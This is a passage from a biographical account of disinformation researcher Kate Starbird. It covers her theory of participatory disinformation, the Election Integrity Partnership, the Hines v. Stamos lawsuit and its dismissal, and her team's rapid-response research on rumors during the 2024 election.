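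These terms help, but they leave a problem with participatory disinformation. Under the theory, almost everyone involved can be sincere, but at least one person must not be. If Trump believed his own claims about the 2020 election, the same rumors could have spread in the same way without being disinformation. Starbird's description of how they spread would still be accurate.

### Is right-wing media like improvised theater?

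After the 2024 election, Starbird developed the idea further in *What Improv Theatre Can Teach Us About Right-Wing Media* (Tomson and Starbird, 2025), an essay first published in The Conversation. The essay compared influencers to improvisers who take suggestions from the audience. Improvisers look for a "game," an unusual idea to build a scene around, and then raise the stakes.

Their example was the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. The claim began in local Facebook groups, where influencers found it and added a misleading photograph of a man carrying a bird. Supporters made AI-generated pictures on the theme, and politicians including Senator Ted Cruz shared them. Trump then repeated the claim in a televised debate on September 10, 2024. His running mate, JD Vance, acknowledged that it might "turn out to be false."

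The comparison describes well how people can work toward the same end without a script or anyone in charge. It works less well if it suggests they are all acting. Vance's remark fits the idea of a performance, but the Arizona woman thought she was reporting a crime.

It is also unclear how much of this is particular to the right. Starbird's doctoral student Anna Beers found that right-wing influencers often shared an audience and played off one another. Starbird said in 2026 that "the left has this, too," but less developed, because Democrats still relied more on traditional news organizations. The essay did not measure the difference between the two sides. In her lecture, Starbird pointed out that Trump's supporters spread far more false claims about the 2020 election, but his side had lost and had more reason to allege fraud. She also cited research by others that found a similar imbalance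 on other topics and in other countries, which is stronger evidence than the 2020 figures alone, and tied the imbalance to right-wing populism rather than traditional conservatism.

A rumor in Montana shows the same process among Democrats. On September 20, 2024, some Montana voters living overseas opened their electronic ballots and found that Kamala Harris was not listed. State officials fixed the error the same day, and PolitiFact reported that it had affected few voters and no printed ballots. People online, mainly Democrats, accused the Republican secretary of state of leaving Harris off deliberately. The liberal group Occupy Democrats made the accusation in an Instagram post that received more than 26,000 likes.

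Starbird and Prochaska opened their 2024 article with this case. As with the Sharpies, people interpreted real evidence through a frame of distrust. The distrust had some basis, since Montana's supreme court had struck down four election laws passed by the Republican legislature earlier that year. But there was little to gain from cheating in a state where Trump led by about 17 points. Starbird and Prochaska did not describe any Democratic leader taking up the accusation, as Trump's family had with the Sharpies. The case therefore supports their claim that anyone can misread evidence this way, but it doesn't show whether Democrats would spread such a rumor as far if their leaders encouraged it.

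### Less data, more doubt

Such questions have become much harder to settle with data. From the Haiti earthquake onward, Starbird could collect tens of millions of tweets a day during a major event. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, the company ended that access and at first asked $42,000 a month for a small part of it. By 2026 she had to pay to download posts and could get at most 10,000 a day. Collecting the Boston data at that rate would take nearly three years.

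The loss has limited what she can say about recent events. She can describe how the pet rumor moved from Facebook to the debate stage, but she has not published counts like those from Boston. She told News Over Noise that she no longer sees enough of X to describe the platform as a whole. It has also affected her teaching. In 2026, she gave students 10,000 posts about Olympic figure skating for an exercise, but the posts contained so much offensive material that she regretted using them.

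AI has made it easier to produce convincing fakes. In her 2025 lecture, Starbird showed an AI-generated picture from that January's Los Angeles fires that was recognizable as fake because it contained an extra letter D. People had been falling for false pictures long before AI, and she also showed a much older one, of a shark supposedly swimming through floodwater, which had reappeared during major hurricanes from 2012 to 2017.

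By 2026 she was more worried about what happens when people stop trusting pictures at all. "Especially with AI," she told News Over Noise, people find it hard to say they can trust the information they have. She recalled writers on the Soviet sphere who had argued that people surrounded by disinformation give up on knowing the truth and turn to authoritarian leaders. She hoped they were wrong. On Art of Citizenry's podcast *How rumors spread*, she said that democracy cannot really work "when people don't think they know what's going on."

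Starbird wants tools that show where a picture came from and how it spread. They might have exposed the photograph of the girl in Boston, but they would have helped less with the Sharpie rumor, because the photographs of the ballots were genuine. Her fear about trust is reasonable, but so far she bases it on her impressions and on older writing about other countries, and she has not published a study that tests it.

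Starbird is currently studying how images on Facebook and Instagram portray WNBA players, and was due to present early results on October 1, 2026. Earlier that year, she told News Over Noise that sports would be a good place to study rumors, because fans are as biased as voters and the research is less likely to divide people politically. The talk's announcement, the University of Washington's *Oct. 1* (2026), however, said the WNBA's growing popularity had already brought harassment of players and attention from political provocateurs, along with new fans and income.

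## The Center for an Informed Public and the dispute over its election work, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019, Starbird and four colleagues at the University of Washington announced the Center for an Informed Public (CIP), which would both study misinformation and teach the public about it. Jevin West, Emma Spiro and Chris Coward came from the university's Information School, Ryan Calo from its law school and Starbird from HCDE. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $600,000, as Holtz reported in *Center for an Informed Public to study and combat misinformation* (2019). The founders wanted to "resist strategic misinformation, promote an informed society, and strengthen democratic discourse." West, who taught a popular course called "Calling Bullshit," was the first director.

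Parry (2019) reported in *Healthier democracy inspires new research center to confront misinformation* that Starbird worried that teaching people how easily others can manipulate them could make them more cynical and stop them from trusting anything. Parry also reported that the founders expected some people to think they meant to stifle conservative views, and that they answered that misinformation came from all sides. More than 400 people attended the launch that December, where Starbird said that everyone was vulnerable and that she had in mind "K-99" education rather than K-12, according to Parry's *Center for an Informed Public launches; UW, WSU to team up* (2019).

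Starbird later became director, though accounts differ on when. When the University of Washington honored her in 2026, it gave her term as 2020 to 2023. But *Fighting the tide* (Grass, 2021) reports that West handed the role over to her in September 2021, and *The Rumor Clinic* (Pulitzer Center, 2024), a profile published that October, reports that Spiro succeeded her in September 2024. Both appeared soon after the changes they describe, so her term probably ran from September 2021 to September 2024. On those dates, West was director during the 2020 election, and Starbird was director when Congress and the courts considered the center's work on it.

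### How the Election Integrity Partnership worked

About 100 days before the 2020 election, the center joined the Stanford Internet Observatory and other research groups in the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP). The groups looked for rumors about voting procedures and for attempts to discredit the result in advance. The Sharpie claim was one of hundreds they found. Undergraduates did much of the work.

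Renée DiResta, who helped lead the project at Stanford, described the procedure in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026). A case began when an analyst noticed a rumor or someone outside the project sent a tip. The partners had told both the Democratic and the Republican national committees they could send tips. The team recorded each case in a ticket, a file in the kind of software IT departments use to track repairs. An analyst marked the material out of scope if it didn't concern the election. When a post seemed to break a platform's election rules in a significant way, the team sometimes shared the ticket with the company, and on some tickets it recommended removing the post. The company then decided what to do.

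The researchers flagged close to 5,000 posts, and the platforms removed roughly 10 percent of them, according to the Pulitzer Center profile. DiResta wrote that the platforms took no action about two thirds of the time. When they did act, she wrote, they "overwhelmingly" added a label, and what they took down was almost entirely threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. But if both sets of figures count the same posts, the platforms removed nearly a third of the posts they acted on, so labels would be the usual response but not the overwhelming one.

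The best-known figure in the dispute, 22 million tweets, came from an analysis after the election in which the researchers counted tweets about the most viral rumors of 2020. According to DiResta, Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official, began claiming in late 2022 that the EIP had gotten 22 million tweets censored. That is more than 4,000 times the number of posts the researchers flagged.

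### The critics' case

The critics' main argument was that officials had used researchers and platforms to get around the First Amendment. The amendment stops the US government from suppressing most speech, including many false statements about politics, but it lets a private company remove what it likes from its own website. In the critics' view, researchers found lawful posts that officials disliked, platforms removed them under government pressure, and no official ever had to issue an order. If that happened, it would be censorship even if it affected only a few posts, so the argument does not depend on the 22 million figure.

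The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee opened an investigation in early 2023 and accused Starbird of supporting a "censorship regime." On May 2 that year, America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, filed a class action, *Hines v. Stamos*, against Starbird and other researchers and institutions involved in the work. The complaint called the research "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history" and said that it had reached millions of posts.

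Some of the facts behind these charges were true. The researchers had asked platforms to remove posts, and the Democratic National Committee had sent them a list of more than 200 web pages and posts. When a Twitter executive emailed Starbird about a new policy, she replied that the company was not moving fast enough, as Walters reported in *University of Washington tries to weather storm of setbacks for misinformation researchers* (2024).

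In December 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect elections, named Starbird to a new outside advisory committee. In 2022 she chaired its group on "misinformation, disinformation, and malinformation" (malinformation is true information used to cause harm). Her critics took these roles as a sign that the researchers were close to the government. But CISA appointed her more than a year after the 2020 election, so the appointment is not evidence that she was working for the agency when the EIP flagged posts.

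The platforms had given conservatives other reasons to be angry. Before the election, Facebook and Twitter temporarily restricted links to a story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. They suspected misinformation, but the story turned out to be true. After the January 6 riot, they banned Trump. Walters noted that the EIP had no part in the laptop decision but got caught up in the backlash.

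The researchers replied that they were private people who had worked in the open and that the platforms had often ignored them. Starbird told the House committee that she had not been trying to censor anybody. In an editorial in *Science*, she and Calo argued that the politicians' real objection was that the research could "blunt ideological campaigns to mislead the public."

That reply is strong on government control but weaker on what the researchers themselves wanted. Someone who recommends that a platform remove a post is trying to limit its spread, even if the post breaks the platform's rules. The EIP had said from the start that it aimed to "detect and mitigate" attempts to keep people from voting or to discredit the election. People can reasonably disagree about whether a university should do that. Whether it broke the law depended on evidence about the government's role, and the lawsuit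 gave the plaintiffs a chance to look for that evidence.

### *Hines v. Stamos*

The plaintiffs were Jill Hines, a co-director of Health Freedom Louisiana who campaigned against COVID-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, founder of the conservative website The Gateway Pundit. They also sued over the Virality Project, a smaller effort that tracked rumors about COVID-19 vaccines.

Terry Doughty, the Louisiana judge in their case, had already shown sympathy for the argument. On July 4, 2023, in a separate case against federal officials, he barred much of the government from contacting social media companies about content. He wrote that the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history." Hines and Hoft were plaintiffs in that case too, but Starbird was not a defendant. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the order in *Murthy v. Missouri*, ruling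 that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

Standing is the right to bring a case in federal court. To have it, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury, be able to trace it to something the defendant did, and seek a remedy that would probably help. Hines and Hoft could both point to action that platforms had taken against them, but it was difficult to connect that action to the researchers.

In December 2024 Doughty refused to dismiss the case and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. America First Legal announced the decision in a press release that began with the word "VICTORY." The group's senior counsel said the evidence would establish that the defendants had taken active steps to censor people.

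Discovery turned up one ticket about Hines. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the EIP its list, which included a post by Hines urging followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 public health emergency. An analyst found nothing about the election in it and marked it out of scope. The next day Facebook removed a different post, in which Hines had shared an article called "Masks Don't Work," and reduced the reach of her page. Hines argued that the timing was evidence that the researchers had drawn Facebook's attention to her. But her lawyers found no message about her from the researchers to any platform, and Facebook left up the post on the Democrats' list. Facebook was also removing and labeling COVID-19 posts on its own, and had labeled about 50 million in April 2020.

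Hoft had a better case, because the researchers had flagged his website. Nineteen tickets from the two projects involved The Gateway Pundit, and on some the researchers recommended removing posts. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, which sides firmly with the defendants, quotes Doughty's account of how the platforms responded. Sometimes a platform answered that it was reviewing the material, and sometimes that the post broke no rules. On other tickets the platform had acted, but Doughty found that none of them showed what it had done because of the researchers. In one case Facebook had labeled the post hours before the researchers contacted it. Hoft also complained that Twitter had suspended his account in February 2021, but the EIP's files contained no communication with Twitter about him in the period before the suspension.

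On July 1, 2026, Doughty dismissed the whole case. He agreed with the defendants that discovery had confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that they had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. He first dismissed the case with prejudice, which would have barred the plaintiffs from suing again over the same claims, then changed the dismissal to one without prejudice. Techdirt noted that he did not explain the change, but dismissal without prejudice is usual when a court decides that it has no power to hear a case.

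Hoft did not appeal, but Hines did. On November 24, 2026, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, ruled against her. Presidents Reagan, George W. Bush and Trump had each appointed one of the judges, as DiResta noted in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. The judges held that timing alone could not connect Facebook's decision to the researchers. Hines's lawyers suggested that Slack or Zoom messages might contain evidence, but they had never asked the lower court to make Stanford look for more. The appeal concerned only Stanford and Alex Stamos, the former director of its Internet Observatory, so the judges did not review the claims against Starbird.

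Neither court decided whether the EIP's dealings with officials and platforms were lawful. The question in these rulings was whether particular plaintiffs could trace their own injuries to the conduct they challenged, so Hines and Hoft would have lost on standing even if the researchers had helped get other people's posts removed. DiResta was right about who won when she wrote that the censorship theory had "lost in every court that has examined the evidence," but the courts ruled only on this narrower question. The judges did not need to rule on Techdirt's argument, which may well be correct, that telling a platform about a post that breaks its rules is itself free speech.

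The rulings still count against the larger theory. The plaintiffs had a judge who had once accepted much of their argument, and more than a year to look for evidence. If the EIP had run a censorship program on the scale they alleged, a prominent target such as Hoft should have been able to find some trace of it in his own case.

### What the dispute cost

The House committee demanded years of Starbird's communications and questioned her for about four hours in June 2023. She told the Pulitzer Center that the interview was "superstressful" because she felt she had to speak in a way that nobody could twist if it leaked. She also received threats and harassment. By the autumn of 2024, she was reluctant even to say that X had become more toxic. "I'm literally afraid to make a statement on the record," she told Walters. She also no longer had the data to prove it.

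DiResta wrote that Stanford spent millions of dollars on its defense. In 2024 it effectively closed the Internet Observatory, and DiResta lost her job. She blamed the combination of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure, and described the process itself as the punishment. The defendants had needed three and a half years to win in court.

Starbird thinks she made the dispute worse by waiting to respond. She recognized early that the story about the EIP would spread, because it mixed real evidence with false conclusions, like the rumors she studied. It was also hard to rebut, since the project had many partners and none of them knew everything the others had done. Other researchers advised her to lie low, and months passed before she published corrections. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, later told her that there is a "golden hour" for answering a false story, which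 Starbird said "we totally missed."

The center kept its main private funders. Spiro lists two Hewlett grants, $1 million for 2023 to 2025 and another $1 million for 2025 to 2027. Knight followed its original $5 million for 2019 to 2025 with $3 million for 2026 to 2029, which is at least as much money a year.

### The 2024 election

In March 2021, the EIP's partners concluded that the conditions that made the project necessary might have worsened. Later that year, the National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a team led by the center, with support from Stanford, to study how researchers could respond quickly to false information. The grant helped pay for the center's work on the 2024 election.

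The team did rapid research, which meant publishing analysis of a rumor while it was still spreading. About 30 professors, graduate students and undergraduates worked in shifts. One group searched social media for new rumors about voting, and another decided which ones to investigate. Danielle Lee Tomson, the team's research manager, jokingly compared the work to an emergency room. The team wrote for journalists, election officials, lawyers and judges, who might have to decide whether to act on a rumor.

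Many of the rumors again started from a real fact. In April 2024, people on X noticed that more than 200 voters appeared to be registered at one house in Seattle. More than 2,000 accounts had shared the claim by the next day. The voter database had a typo, and the correct address belonged to a charity that lets homeless people receive mail there.

The team also followed rumors on the left. After a gunman tried to kill Trump in July, anti-Trump accounts claimed that he had staged the attack. Those claims peaked within two hours and mostly faded once reporters established what had happened, though some people kept looking for clues in the color of the blood on his ear. Starbird remembers telling guests at a party to calm down because the attack was not staged.

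With little data from X, the researchers needed other ways to see what was spreading. The company Open Measures helped them follow smaller platforms such as Truth Social and Gab. On TikTok, one researcher lingered on right-wing videos and another on left-wing ones, and they compared what the app showed them next. The center also worked with The Seattle Times and the television station KING 5 on a poll (Center for an Informed Public, 2024) that asked people in Washington State about trust in elections.

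The team's work on overseas ballots shows how it analyzed a rumor and how hard it was to do so quickly. In early September, The Gateway Pundit, whose founder was then suing Starbird, claimed that Democrats planned to steal the election with fraudulent votes from abroad. Its evidence was a real Democratic memo about reaching nine million overseas voters. That number was far too high, and the website treated it as proof of a plan to add fake votes. On September 23, Trump wrote that Democrats were "getting ready to CHEAT!" and named UOCAVA, the law that lets Americans abroad vote.

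On October 1 the researchers published a long article on the rumor and warned that it might grow. They explained that it combined an unfamiliar acronym with a belief many people already held, that noncitizens were voting illegally. Little had been written about UOCAVA, so anyone who searched for the term was also likely to find the accusation. The article explains well why the rumor appealed to people, but its warning came well after any golden hour, because Trump had taken up the story eight days earlier.

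Starbird acknowledges that she cannot easily measure whether such articles help. She says the aim is to help decision-makers understand a rumor, not necessarily to stop it. They soon had decisions to make, because news emerged within days that Republican groups had gone to court over overseas voting in Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Starbird and her colleagues later wrote that such lawsuits put a rumor into the public record and give it "a patina of legitimacy."
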